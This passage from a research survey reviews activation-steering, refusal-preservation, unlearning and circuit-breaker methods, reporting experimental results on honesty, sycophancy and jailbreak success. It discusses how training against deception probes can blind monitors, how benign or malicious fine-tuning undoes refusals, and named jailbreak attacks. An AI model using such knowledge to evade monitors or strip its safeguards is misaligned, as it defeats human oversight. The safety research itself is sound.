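where h is the activation at the same newline. This is a quarter of Fraser and Wielopolski's anchor term, so it is at most 0.5. Ackerman describes the factor of 0.5 as a maximum value that prevents overfitting. It caps the loss, but the minimum is still at perfect alignment. A second loss with a lower weight trained the model to give the right answer letter, which kept its output from degenerating. The vector loss applied at layers 11 to 17 and changed two of the attention matrices there, the ones that produce the values and the output.

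This loss pulls every training prompt toward v, whereas Fraser and Wielopolski's anchor pulled only examples labelled as the concept. If the training succeeded completely, every prompt would score as equally honest along v, and a monitor could no longer use v to detect dishonesty. Training against a deception probe carries a similar risk. Ackerman tested what the model wrote but did not test whether v could still detect dishonesty.

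For comparison, he trained another copy on the answer letters alone. On simple facts, both forms of training slightly improved the model's accuracy, which was already high. On questions about common misconceptions, such as why matadors wave red capes, training toward the vector improved accuracy significantly, while adding the vector during generation had little effect. These questions have correct answers, so the model may have become more accurate without becoming more honest.

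The open-ended tests come closer to measuring honesty. They used 20 morally ambiguous questions and 21 prompts that gave the model a reason to lie, such as one that asked it to play a travel agent who earns commission on a dirty resort. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each modified model's replies with the original model's. The table shows how often they judged each one more honest. The remaining cases were ties.

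| Modified model | Rater | Moral questions: modified / original (%) | Lying prompts: modified / original (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector added during generation | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 / 20 | 62 / 38 |
| | GPT-4 | 50 / 20 | 52 / 38 |
| Trained on answers alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 / 30 | 33 / 24 |
| | GPT-4 | 30 / 35 | 38 / 14 |
| Trained toward the vector | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65 / 15 | 71 / 19 |
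| | GPT-4 | 60 / 15 | 76 / 10 |

Only the model trained toward the vector differed significantly from the original. But the samples are small, since 65 against 15 percent means 13 questions against 3. The raters saw each pair in both orders, and a changed verdict counted as a tie. Agreement between raters ranged from fair to high. They may also have rewarded tone, since Ackerman describes the honesty-tuned model as compulsively earnest.

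Training's advantage over steering is less certain. In direct comparisons on all 41 prompts, the raters preferred the trained model in 51 to 54 percent of cases and the steered model in 27 percent, but the difference was not significant. Training was also slightly, but not significantly, better than steering at making the model dishonest. Training toward the reversed vector made the model clearly less honest than the original, so anyone with the weights could use the same method to undo honesty training.

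The model trained on answers alone is a weak baseline because it learned only to choose between two letters, while the test required free text. Its training also included none of the information in the honest and dishonest characters used to derive the vector. A fairer baseline would train on the full replies that the model writes when told to be honest, with that instruction removed. Both methods would then use the same information, so comparing them would show whether the internal target helps.

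Tuning did not reduce the models' general language ability, judging by how well they predicted ordinary text. However, the tuned models seemed more sensitive than the original to small changes in a prompt's wording. Ackerman left robustness to malicious prompts for future work.

### Learning the intervention from contrast pairs

*AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) argues that the vector separating honest from dishonest prompts may not be the best one for changing behaviour. The method keeps the measured contrast as a reference and learns how to change the weights.

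The training data consists of 800 pairs of prompts, which Clark calls incomplete contrast pairs. The prompts in each pair differ in a persona phrase, "You are honest" or "You are dishonest", and stop before the model replies. Their activations at the last token are about 95 percent the same. If the two prompts would have led to different replies, the small difference d between their activations should contain some of the information that separates those replies. The method doesn't require anyone to label replies as honest or dishonest.

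The method factors selected weight matrices into input directions, output directions and strengths, using a singular value decomposition. It then learns to rotate the input directions and adjust the strengths. A setting of +1 applies the change and −1 applies its opposite. Let δ₊ and δ₋ be the resulting changes in the difference between the paired activations. The core of the loss is

cos(δ₊, d) · cos(δ₋, d),

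which is negative when the two settings move the difference in opposite directions along d. Cosines of 0.8 and −0.6, for instance, give −0.48. Further terms keep the change within a relevant subspace, limit how much the model's word choices can shift, and make the two settings change its preferences in opposite ways.

Swapping the cosines gives the same product, so which setting is honest depends on the random seed, not the loss. Clark identifies the honest setting afterwards with a small validation set. The axis therefore comes from the measured contrast, and training determines its sign and how the weights produce the shift.

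Clark tested the method on 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas. His score rises when answers to questions about honesty change in the intended direction, and falls when answers change on 40 unrelated questions, such as arithmetic problems and favourite colours. On Gemma-3-1B, AntiPaSTO scored 31.2, compared with 13.0 for a prompt written by another language model and 4.5 for a simple honesty prompt.

AntiPaSTO scored higher because it intervened more strongly, not more selectively. It changed 29.9 percent of the honesty answers, about three times the simple prompt's 10.0 percent, but it also changed 47.0 percent of the unrelated answers, three and a half times the prompt's 13.4 percent.

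A fixed vector added during generation scored 0 and changed no answers, even on the unrelated questions. This suggests the vector was too weak to have an effect, so the score is little evidence that its direction was wrong, and it isn't strong evidence for learning the intervention.

The learned method's results also varied across seeds, with a standard deviation of about 5 to 7 points. Larger models often needed a search over settings. With that search, Gemma-3-12B reached 43.9, but Llama-3.1-8B never got above 9.4.

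### Matching activations about oneself and others

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) train a model to process prompts about another person in the same way as prompts about itself. Their method, Self-Other Overlap fine-tuning, does not use an honesty vector. It draws on empathy research that associates altruism with greater overlap between the brain's responses to one's own experiences and to other people's.

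In the main scenario, the model is given the role of someone who wants to steal an expensive object and knows which room it is in. A burglar called Bob wants the same object and asks where it is. Pointing Bob to the room with a cheap object counts as deception. The training prompts come in pairs, one asking which room the model would suggest to itself and the other asking which room it would suggest to Bob. The loss is the mean squared difference between the activations for the two prompts at the output of one attention layer.

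The model being trained produces both activations, so neither is a fixed target. The loss would also reach zero if the model produced the same meaningless activation for both prompts, much as trainable class centres can shrink to the origin. The language-model experiments had no loss term to prevent this, so Carauleanu and colleagues checked for damage with MT-Bench, a general test of conversation scored out of 10.

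The table gives rates of deceptive replies, followed by the MT-Bench scores. Arrows show the change from before to after fine-tuning.

| | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 27B | CalmeRys 78B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar scenario (%) | 73.6 → 17.3 | 100 → 9.4 | 100 → 2.7 |
| Same scenario with an honesty prompt, no fine-tuning (%) | 73.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Treasure hunt (%) | 100 → 99.7 | 100 → 0 | 99.6 → 0 |
| Escape room (%) | 98.8 → 59.2 | 98.8 → 6.6 | 100 → 0.5 |
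| MT-Bench score | 7.26 → 7.30 | 8.81 → 8.40 | 8.96 → 8.50 |

The treasure hunt and escape room were not in the training data, so the larger models generalised well beyond the wording of the burglar scenario. The models could still tell themselves apart from Bob. When asked where Bob thought an object was, the two smaller models stayed at 100 percent accuracy and CalmeRys fell to 95.2 percent.

It is less clear that the models learned honesty. A model choosing a room for itself picks the one with the expensive object, which is also the honest answer to Bob. A model could therefore pass by answering Bob as if choosing for itself, without any general tendency to tell the truth. To distinguish the two, Bob could ask for the cheap object while the model still wanted the expensive one. A model answering as if for itself would then name the wrong room.

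Carauleanu and colleagues compared their method with an honesty prompt but not with ordinary fine-tuning on honest answers. Their results show that matching activations can change this behaviour, but not that it works better than training on the behaviour directly.

### Whether there is one honesty direction

A fixed vector is most useful if different ways of measuring honesty give the same direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) compared a difference in means with the weight vector of a logistic regression probe. The data came from scenarios in which the model had made a mistake and was told either to report it truthfully or to deflect. Averaged over layers, the cosine between the two directions was 0.94 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.80 in Qwen3.6-27B, or angles of about 20 and 37 degrees. For compassion,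 the cosines were 0.99 and 0.98.

Herbster and colleagues attribute the lower agreement in Qwen to greater overlap between its honest and dishonest activations, which moves the probe's direction further from the difference in means. The two directions still agree much more closely than the refusal vectors that Cheng and colleagues compared, which had cosines of 0.10 to 0.42. But both honesty directions were computed from the same activations, so the comparison tests only the effect of changing the formula. A different set of honesty prompts could give a different direction.

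One steering method used the probe's direction and threshold to change only the tokens that fell on the dishonest side. Its two versions raised Llama's MASK honesty score from 53.6 percent to 81.2 and 75.5 percent. The direction separated honest from dishonest reports well, but the version with the larger gain reduced general ability because tokens in neutral text, where honesty was not at issue, often fell near the threshold or on the dishonest side of it.

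The vector also kept working after further training. Herbster and colleagues applied it to a copy of Llama that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on risky financial data. The model's MASK score rose from 46.2 percent to 79.4 and 74.6 percent. They conclude that the fine-tuning did not rotate the honesty direction. Successful steering is only indirect evidence of this, because a vector can still work after the concept's direction has partly rotated, as in the earlier 60-degree example. Comparing the directions before and after fine-tuning would be a more direct test.

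### How far truth directions transfer

Researchers have studied factual truth more thoroughly than honesty. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang et al., 2025) found that only some language models have a consistent truth direction, and that it tends to be stronger in more capable models. Probes trained on simple statements also worked on logical variations of those statements and on question answering.

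Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found narrower transfer. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onward. But it classified negated statements the wrong way round between layers 4 and 10, and classified them well only from the middle layers onward. At layer 25, a probe trained on counting over lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the model represented the answer, but in a different direction.

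Instructions also changed the truth direction. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements introduced by "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two directions were almost perpendicular. Different wordings of the instruction gave similar directions, so the direction depended mainly on whether the model was reading a statement or evaluating it.

A low cosine between two probes can exaggerate how differently they behave. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that activations vary along relatively few directions, and that differences between probes in other directions hardly affect their readings. For example, the probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine of −0.8, but they rank every input identically if activations vary only in the first coordinate.

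To account for this, they weight the cosine by the covariance Σ of the test activations:

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂).

This is the correlation between the two probes' readings on the test data. In the example, it equals 1. Across pairs of datasets in Llama-3.3-70B, it explained 98 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine. The close fit is partly expected, because a probe whose readings match those of an accurate probe must also be accurate.

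### Factual truth and the intent to deceive

Ying and colleagues tested whether probes for truth also detect lies. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, including empirical facts, logic and fiction, transferred well to the others. But the probes performed near chance (AUROC of about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its original answer to agree with the user.

The probes performed about as badly, with an AUROC around 0.55, when the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest. In that test, a false statement met the user's expectations and a true one counted as a lie. A probe that tracked only factual truth would therefore rank nearly every pair in the wrong order and score near 0, while one that tracked compliance with expectations would score near 1. The actual result suggests that the probes picked up a mixture of signals, which makes "the truth direction"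 an unreliable substitute for an honesty direction.

A probe trained on all the datasets together worked well on all of them, so a shared direction exists even though training on one dataset doesn't find it. When used to steer Llama-3.1-8B, directions specific to one kind of truth or lie increased the model's preference for correct answers over incorrect ones by an average of 0.05 on a log-probability scale, while the shared direction reduced it by 0.07. The effects were small, and the test covered only factual questions, which favours directions measured on facts. The results still give a developer some reason to use a broad direction for monitoring and a narrower one as a training target.

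Chat training also changes how these directions relate to each other. In the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, probes trained on factual and other non-ethical truths detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74. In the chat versions, the figures fell to 0.62 and 0.59. An honesty direction fixed before chat training may therefore miss more sycophantic lies in the finished model.

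## Holding a safety direction in place during fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune a finished chat model on their own data, and this can weaken its refusals even when the data is harmless. In one example from *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at first refused to explain how to rob a bank. After 200 training steps on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions, it gave a plan for the robbery. When it was instead given the same amount of training on school maths problems, it still refused.

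They fine-tuned seven chat models three times on each dataset. In all 21 runs on Alpaca, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled rose by at least 10 percentage points, with a median rise of 22. Fine-tuning on maths or medical questions usually changed this share by only a few points, although the maths problems weakened refusals in one model.

A developer can try to prevent this by measuring the refusal direction before fine-tuning and penalising any movement along it. The main example is ProCon, short for projection constraint.

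### How far the refusal direction drifts

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) began *Anchoring Refusal Direction* by measuring how the refusal direction changes when nothing constrains it. They fine-tuned chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B for 10 passes through 6,659 worked reasoning problems and 10,000 Alpaca dialogues. They used LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the existing weights. At several checkpoints, they recomputed the refusal direction in every layer and took its cosine with the original.

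The direction drifted in all three models, most sharply in the first epoch. Du and colleagues attribute this early change to the high initial loss, which leads to large weight updates. In the Llama models, the drift tended to grow with depth. In Qwen2, it was largest in the middle layers but also strong in the deepest ones.

A cosine detects only rotation, so if the difference between the harmful and harmless means shrinks from (2, 0) to (0.8, 0), the cosine stays at 1 even though the gap is 60 percent smaller. Cao and colleagues measured the gap along each model's original refusal direction, relative to the scatter within each class. Across the 138 fine-tuned models in their full study, those whose refusals had weakened by at least 10 points kept a median of 43 percent of the original separation, while the others kept 88 percent. A frozen probe at the last token before the reply showed that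 harmful requests had moved toward the harmless side, while harmless requests had stayed in place.

### A penalty for moving along the direction

Before fine-tuning, ProCon records the projection z₀ = r·x for every response token in the training data, where x is the token's activation and r is the original refusal direction at that layer. The fine-tuning loss is then

L = L_task + α Σ |z − z₀|,

where z is the token's current projection onto r and the sum runs over all layers and response tokens. The direction is the same for every token in a layer, but each token has its own target position along it.

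Suppose r is (1, 0) and a token's activation starts at (3, 1), so z₀ is 3. If training moves the activation to (2.5, 4), the projection falls to 2.5 and the penalty is 0.5α. The three-unit change in the second coordinate doesn't add to the penalty, so the model can still use that coordinate to learn the task.

The penalty has the same slope, α, however small the deviation. If activations could move freely, a token's activation would leave its starting value only if each unit of movement lowered the task loss by more than α. For example, if a unit of movement lowered the task loss by 0.5, the activation would move if α were 0.1 but not if α were 1. A weak constraint therefore allows the movements that help the task most, but strengthening it can block even those.

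In the experiments, models trained with α at 0.1 or 0.2 throughout kept their task gains and became somewhat safer, while those trained with α at 1 or 2 became safer still but lost some of the task gains. Du and colleagues therefore tried applying the strong constraint only during a warm-up, when drift is sharpest, followed by ordinary fine-tuning. The Llama models needed about four warm-up epochs and Qwen2 about sixteen. Adding 1,000 safety examples to the training data roughly halved the warm-up needed.

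### Safety and task scores

The table gives average attack success rates over two sets of plain harmful requests and four kinds of jailbreak. An attack counts as successful unless the reply contains a phrase from a list of typical refusals. For the last column, the fine-tuning data also included 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. SWAT, the strongest baseline, also has a warm-up stage but doesn't use the refusal direction. Its warm-up shifts more of the learning to modules whose changes do little damage to safety. Dashes mark combinations that Du and colleagues did not report.

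| Attack success (%) | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 | Llama 2 with harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.1 | 5.7 | 18.9 | 6.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2 | 71.3 | 69.1 | 67.1 |
| SWAT | 27.8 | 31.4 | 55.9 | 53.4 |
| Weak ProCon throughout | 28.8 | 62.7 | 36.3 | 56.0 |
| ProCon warm-up | 20.5 | 37.9 | 33.5 | 39.8 |
| Safety examples alone | 35.3 | – | – | 46.4 |
| SWAT with safety examples | 24.8 | 11.0 | 20.9 | 32.0 |
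| Weak ProCon with safety examples | 17.0 | 12.5 | 21.2 | 21.6 |
| ProCon warm-up with safety examples | 12.9 | 9.2 | 17.6 | 15.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the harmless data raised accuracy on the reasoning task from 41.6 to 66.0 percent in Llama 2, from 73.6 to 76.6 in Llama 3 and from 63.4 to 75.0 in Qwen2. Every method in the table scored within 1.6 points of ordinary fine-tuning. With 500 test questions, differences of that size could easily be noise.

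The constraint's effect varied between models. On Llama 3, the weak version barely helped, and SWAT did better than the ProCon warm-up until Du and colleagues added safety examples. The success rate may also overstate how much those examples helped. On Llama 2 with harmless data, adding them to the warm-up version cut the success rate from 20.5 to 12.9 percent, and the model used refusal phrases more often. But the average harmfulness of its replies, which GPT-4o rated from 1 to 5, did not fall. It was 1.39 without the examples and 1.44 with them.

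### Whether drift causes the loss of refusals

Du and colleagues conclude that drift is one of the main causes of weaker refusals, because ProCon reduces both. But the penalty could also reduce both by limiting how much fine-tuning changes the model in general. They did not test this by penalising movement along a random direction. They did rule out the longer training as an explanation, because safety got worse when they extended ordinary fine-tuning to the same number of epochs.

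The safety examples make the best results harder to interpret. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few safety examples can restore refusals after harmless fine-tuning, so they can have a large effect without any constraint. The table includes all four combinations for Llama 2. The warm-up cut attack success from 61.2 to 20.5 percent without safety examples and from 35.3 to 12.9 percent with them, so the constraint contributed in both cases. When maths problems were the only task data, attack success was 40.6 percent with safety examples and 9.5 percent with both the examples and the constraint. There is no run with safety examples alone for Llama 3 or Qwen2. On Llama 3, SWAT with the same examples came within two points of ProCon, so the examples may account for most of the improvement there.

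The constraint and the safety examples may also work together. With harmless data, ProCon constrains only responses to harmless requests. In Cao and colleagues' models, harmful requests moved along the probe's direction, but harmless ones hardly did. If the same is true here, the penalty affects harmful requests only indirectly, through the weights that all inputs share. Adding safety examples would apply the constraint to harmful requests directly.

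Timing offers some support for the causal claim. In the runs that Cao and colleagues followed, the models whose refusals eventually weakened had a median of 50 percent of the original separation left after 25 of 200 steps, and 45 percent at the end. Compliance with harmful requests had risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points by step 25. Most of the drift therefore came before most of the rise in compliance, as we would expect if drift were the cause. But compliance rose another 13 points while the separation barely changed, which suggests that something else also mattered. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim.

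Fine-tuning could also leave the projection unchanged but make later layers depend on it less. Suppose the refusal direction is (1, 0) and a later layer computes a refusal score w·h from the activation h = (3, 1), with w = (1, 0). If fine-tuning changes w to (0, 1), the score drops from 3 to 1, although the projection onto the refusal direction is still 3. ProCon makes this harder by constraining every layer, but only on the training examples. It also does not constrain other directions, and changes along them could make a compliant first word more likely.

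Several results show that behaviour can change while an internal signal stays in place:

- At the last token of the request itself, Cao and colleagues' frozen harmfulness probe kept 97 to 113 percent of its separation in all 138 models, including one that fulfilled 91.7 percent of harmful requests. The models still registered the harm but refused less.
- *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) covers the reverse case. Steering reduced the average refusal rate from 90 to 6 percent. Later fine-tuning brought refusals partly back in some models and fully back in SOLAR-10.7B, without reversing the change to the weights.
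- In the misaligned Llama model that Herbster and colleagues steered with its original honesty vector, honesty recovered, but the rate of misaligned replies fell only from 40.7 percent to 24.2 and 20.8 percent.

A more direct test of Du and colleagues' claim would be to restore the original projections of harmful requests in a fine-tuned model and check whether the model refuses those requests again.

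### Protecting more than one direction

*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) extends the constraint to a subspace of several refusal directions. It freezes the model's weights and trains small edits to the activations. The penalty on an edit δ is ‖Pδ‖², where P projects onto the refusal subspace.

In the RefusalGuard experiments, models were fine-tuned on 10 harmful examples. After ordinary LoRA training, attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct succeeded 70.5 percent of the time on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. With RefusalGuard, the rate was 0.85 percent, but accuracy on maths problems was lower, at 67.0 percent compared with 76.0 percent for LoRA. Activation edits without the penalty also weakened refusals quickly, which suggests that the penalty matters. However, 21 percent of RefusalGuard's replies in the same results were rated at or near the highest level of harmfulness. That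 is hard to reconcile with an attack success rate below 1 percent, so the success rate needs checking.

The lower maths score fits a more general objection from Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* that no linear subspace holds safety alone. They fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80 percent maths problems and 20 percent harmful examples, then removed the part of the weight change that lay along the main directions of earlier alignment training. Harmfulness and maths accuracy fell together. Compared with removing random directions, accuracy fell faster and harmfulness fell at a similar rate. ProCon limits one number per token at each layer instead of removing parts of a weight change. This much smaller restriction may be why its weak version preserved task accuracy.

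### Adding an unwanted trait during training

Preventative steering also uses a fixed vector during fine-tuning, but it adds the vector to the activations instead of penalising movement along it. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector v is a difference-in-means vector for a trait such as sycophancy. The developer adds a multiple of it, εv, during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards.

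Adding a trait's vector during fine-tuning can keep the model from learning the trait. Suppose that fitting some sycophantic training data requires a projection of 3 along v, and the model starts at 1. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until the projection reaches 3. If the developer adds 2 during training, the projection is already 3, so fitting the data doesn't require the weights to raise it. When the developer removes the vector, the projection returns to 1. If the developer adds 3 instead, the total is 4, and training lowers the model's own contribution to 0. Once the vector is removed, the model is less sycophantic than it was originally.

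In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) found this pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on responses with an "evil" persona. Gradient descent pushed activations toward the trait without the vector and away from it with the vector. The model's projection onto the trait direction was 5.7 higher than the original model's after ordinary fine-tuning, and 7.0 lower after preventative steering.

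Ordinary training produced an evil score of 91.7 out of 100. Preventative steering reduced it to 33.3 at ε = 2 and 2.8 at ε = 9. A random vector of the same length left 98 percent of the trait in place, so the reduction depended on the vector's direction. ProCon lacks a comparable control. Preventative steering also interfered with other learning. When the same training responses were all in capital letters, the ordinarily trained model wrote 99.4 percent of its letters in capitals, compared with 50.8 percent for the steered model at ε = 2.

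Grant and colleagues also tested the gradient's role. In one epoch of training without steering, they forced the part of the gradient along the trait direction to push activations away from the trait. The evil score was 0.5, compared with 90.0 without the change. The same manipulation along a random direction had no effect. When they only removed the part of the gradient along the trait direction, the score was still 89.6. A developer therefore can't prevent a trait just by removing the direct training pressure along its direction, because changes made for other reasons can also produce it.

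Preventative steering can reduce accuracy on newly learned facts less than subtracting the vector from the finished model does. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 new facts, which also made it hallucinate more. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 93 percent accuracy on the facts. Both forms of steering could bring hallucination back to its original level, but accuracy was then 79 percent with preventative steering and 37 percent with subtraction.

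### Replications and failures in 2026

The method had mixed results on other traits and models. Grant and colleagues tested six traits on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the evil persona on three more models. In all nine settings, adding the vector reversed the gradient or made it push harder against the trait, but the size of the shift did not predict how well the defence worked. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the hallucination score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0. In Qwen3-4B, it fell from 99.2 to 98.5, while the same strength of steering cut the score for talking like a pirate from 95.2 to 2.5.

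*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) also reports little success with hallucination. At the strongest setting, hallucination scores in three models were still between 70.0 and 94.6 percent. Sycophancy scores ranged from 27.9 to 76.4 percent. Chen and Arditi may have done better because they steered every layer and trained on true facts, whereas Grant's and Tang's groups steered one layer and trained on responses that displayed the trait.

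In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the hallucination vector also had a large side effect on refusals, larger than its effect on hallucination. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data had made the models much more willing to fulfil harmful requests. Adding the vector during training reduced attack success from 72.3 to 4.4 percent in Qwen2.5-7B, from 91.2 to 6.3 percent in Qwen2.5-14B and from 61.0 to 22.0 percent in Llama-3.1-8B.

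This side effect was helpful, but the sycophancy vector's side effects were smaller and less consistent. In Llama, the vector raised attack success from 8.2 to 11.9 percent on one benchmark and lowered compliance on another. In the larger Qwen model, compliance with one set of unsafe prompts rose from 42 to 59 percent. Each result comes from a single run, so some of the smaller changes may be noise. Scores on a general knowledge test barely moved, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed all of these changes.

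*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan et al., 2026) compared training-time defences on nine tasks whose data taught a wanted and an unwanted trait together. Preventative steering and inoculation prompting, which tells the model to show the unwanted trait during training, were among the best existing methods on average. Both did better than concept ablation, which removes the trait's directions from the activations during training. The paper's own method replaces the fixed steering vector with a small trained module that produces the unwanted trait and that the developer later discards. It achieved better trade-offs on average, but the uncertainty was large.

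### Who runs the fine-tuning

ProCon and preventative steering work only if the defender runs the training. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can add the penalty or the vector to every job, even when a customer uploads harmful examples. In both Du and colleagues' attack setting and Asif and Amiri's ten-example test, the attacker likewise supplies the data while the defender chooses the loss.

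Someone who downloads the weights can fine-tune the model without either protection. They could also reverse preventative steering. In the earlier example, subtracting 2 during training would push the model's own projection up to 5 to fit the same data, so the finished model would show the trait more strongly. ProCon preserves the refusal direction, so an attacker can still find and remove it, as in Arditi and colleagues' experiments.

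The evidence for these methods therefore concerns stability under the defender's own training. Du and colleagues also found some resistance to jailbreak prompts, but they did not test edits to activations or fine-tuning by someone who leaves out the constraint. Their closest test was of the warm-up version of ProCon, which kept much of its benefit through a later stage of unconstrained training. That stage reused the warm-up data, which the model had already adapted to under the constraint. An attacker would use new data, and the high initial loss on that data could cause the sharp early drift that the warm-up was meant to prevent.

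## Unlearning and circuit breakers: where to send harmful representations

Protecting a model's refusals leaves its harmful knowledge intact, so an attacker who gets past the refusals can still use it. Unlearning methods and circuit breakers try to make the knowledge itself unusable. They train the model so that hazardous text produces activations that later layers can't turn into a useful answer, while ordinary text produces the same activations as before. The developer has to choose whether to send the hazardous activations to a point fixed in advance, to anywhere but their old position, or to a cluster learned during training.

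### One random vector for all hazardous text

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) comes from Li and colleagues, who also built *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. RMU uses a forget set of hazardous text and a retain set of ordinary text. At one layer of the model, the loss is

‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α‖h(y) − h₀(y)‖²,

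where x is a passage from the forget set, y is a passage from the retain set, h is the activation in the model being trained and h₀ is the activation in a frozen copy. The vector u is a random unit vector that stays the same throughout training, c sets the length of the target, and α weights the two terms. The first term, the forget loss, pulls hazardous activations to c·u. The second, the retain loss, keeps ordinary activations where they were.

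If u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, every hazardous passage has the target (6, 8), whether it concerns viruses or malware. Later layers then receive nearly the same vector each time, with little information about what the user asked. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) argue in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* that this makes the model less confident in its next token, so it writes wrong or nonsensical answers. They also connect this loss of information to RMU's resistance to jailbreaks. An automated attack searches for prompt changes that make a harmful answer more likely, and it has little to guide the search if every change leads to the same activation.

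The right length c depends on the layer. Dang and colleagues found that the forget loss fails to converge when the activations are longer than c, which makes RMU less effective in the middle and later layers. Their variant, Adaptive RMU, keeps the direction u but replaces c with β‖h₀(x)‖, a multiple of the original activation's length. With β = 5, activations of length 4 and 30 get targets of length 20 and 150.

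One version of *The WMDP Benchmark* describes a related method, CUT, which uses a meaningful direction instead of a random one. Its target is h₀(x) + c·v, where v is the activation for a prompt that calls the model a novice at some topic, minus the activation for a prompt that calls it an expert. The rationale was that a direction representing the absence of knowledge would be more precise than a generic one. CUT lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, a small chat model, on the biology questions from 65.5 to 29.3 percent, where random guessing scores 25. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 58.5 to 57.0 percent, but it lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. RMU works with a random vector, so the direction doesn't need to represent anything to disrupt the answers.

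### Ruling out the old position

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, dropped the fixed destination. Their main method, representation rerouting, compares each activation on harmful text with the frozen copy's activation on the same text. The loss is

a·max(0, cos(h(x), h₀(x))) + b·‖h(y) − h₀(y)‖,

where x is harmful text and y is ordinary text. Over the course of training, a falls to half its starting value while b rises from zero to match it.

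The first term is zero once the new activation is at least 90 degrees from the old one. If the old activation was (3, 1), then (−1, 3), (1, −3) and (−3, −1) all make this term zero. The loss sets no specific target for a harmful activation, so training determines which of the allowed directions it takes.

A network could satisfy this loss without removing the information by rotating every harmful activation 90 degrees, as in the earlier rotation example. In more dimensions, it could rotate the coordinates in pairs. Reversing the rotation would restore every activation exactly. The model's answers would still break down, because the later layers were trained on the old encoding, but the knowledge would remain in a form that further training could make readable again.

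Zou and colleagues train on harmful replies more than on harmful requests. Countless prompts can produce the same harmful reply, so they argue that a developer needs to cover only the replies. Llama-3-8B normally refuses harmful requests, so they removed those requests from its training data and kept the harmful replies, which made the model process the harmful content. Training ran for 150 steps and took about 20 minutes on one GPU.

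The table gives the attack success rates from 2024. GCG appends tokens that it finds by following gradients. PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the prompt, and prefilling supplies the first words of the model's reply. The embedding attack optimises the vectors that the model converts its input tokens into. The refusal attack edits activations at several layers to suppress refusal.

| Attack success (%) | Llama-3-8B, original | Llama-3-8B, rerouted | Mistral-7B, original | Mistral-7B, rerouted |
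|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12.4 | 1.2 | 57.8 | 4.9 |
| GCG | 44.5 | 2.5 | 88.7 | 11.2 |
| PAIR | 18.7 | 7.5 | 69.5 | 23.3 |
| Prefilling | 84.9 | 3.3 | 95.0 | 4.9 |
| Input embeddings | 80.4 | 9.6 | 92.1 | 15.7 |
| Refusal attack | 91.2 | 8.7 | 73.7 | 6.2 |
| Average of ten settings | 38.1 | 3.8 | 76.7 | 9.8 |

The refusal attack, which exploits the weakness Arditi and colleagues found in ordinary chat models, had little effect here because the defence doesn't depend on the model refusing. The defence made the model only slightly worse in ordinary use. Llama-3's MT-Bench score fell from 8.05 to 8.00, and the share of harmless requests it refused rose from 2.2 to 6.2 percent.

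Later evaluations were less favourable. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which circuit breakers were less robust to embedding attacks. It also describes a newer prompt attack, REINFORCE, that often succeeded according to an automated judge. However, many of the replies counted as successes degenerated into stuttering text that would be of little use to an attacker, so the success rate overstates the harm.

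A developer could instead leave the activations unchanged and stop the reply when a probe detects harm. Zou and colleagues tried this on Llama-3 in five of the settings, with the probes tuned to block about as many harmless requests as the rerouted model refused. Attacks succeeded 9.0 percent of the time with a linear probe, 6.8 percent with a small neural network as the probe, and 3.1 percent with rerouting. The test was easier for the probes than for rerouting, because the attackers didn't know the probes were there.

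### Constant, changing and reference-based targets

Zou and colleagues also tried a different target while keeping the rest of their method the same. This is the closest thing to a direct test of a fixed anchor against a reference-based target. The table gives average attack success over six attacks.

| Target for harmful activations | Llama-3-8B (%) | Mistral-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One constant random vector, as in RMU | did not converge | 2.8 |
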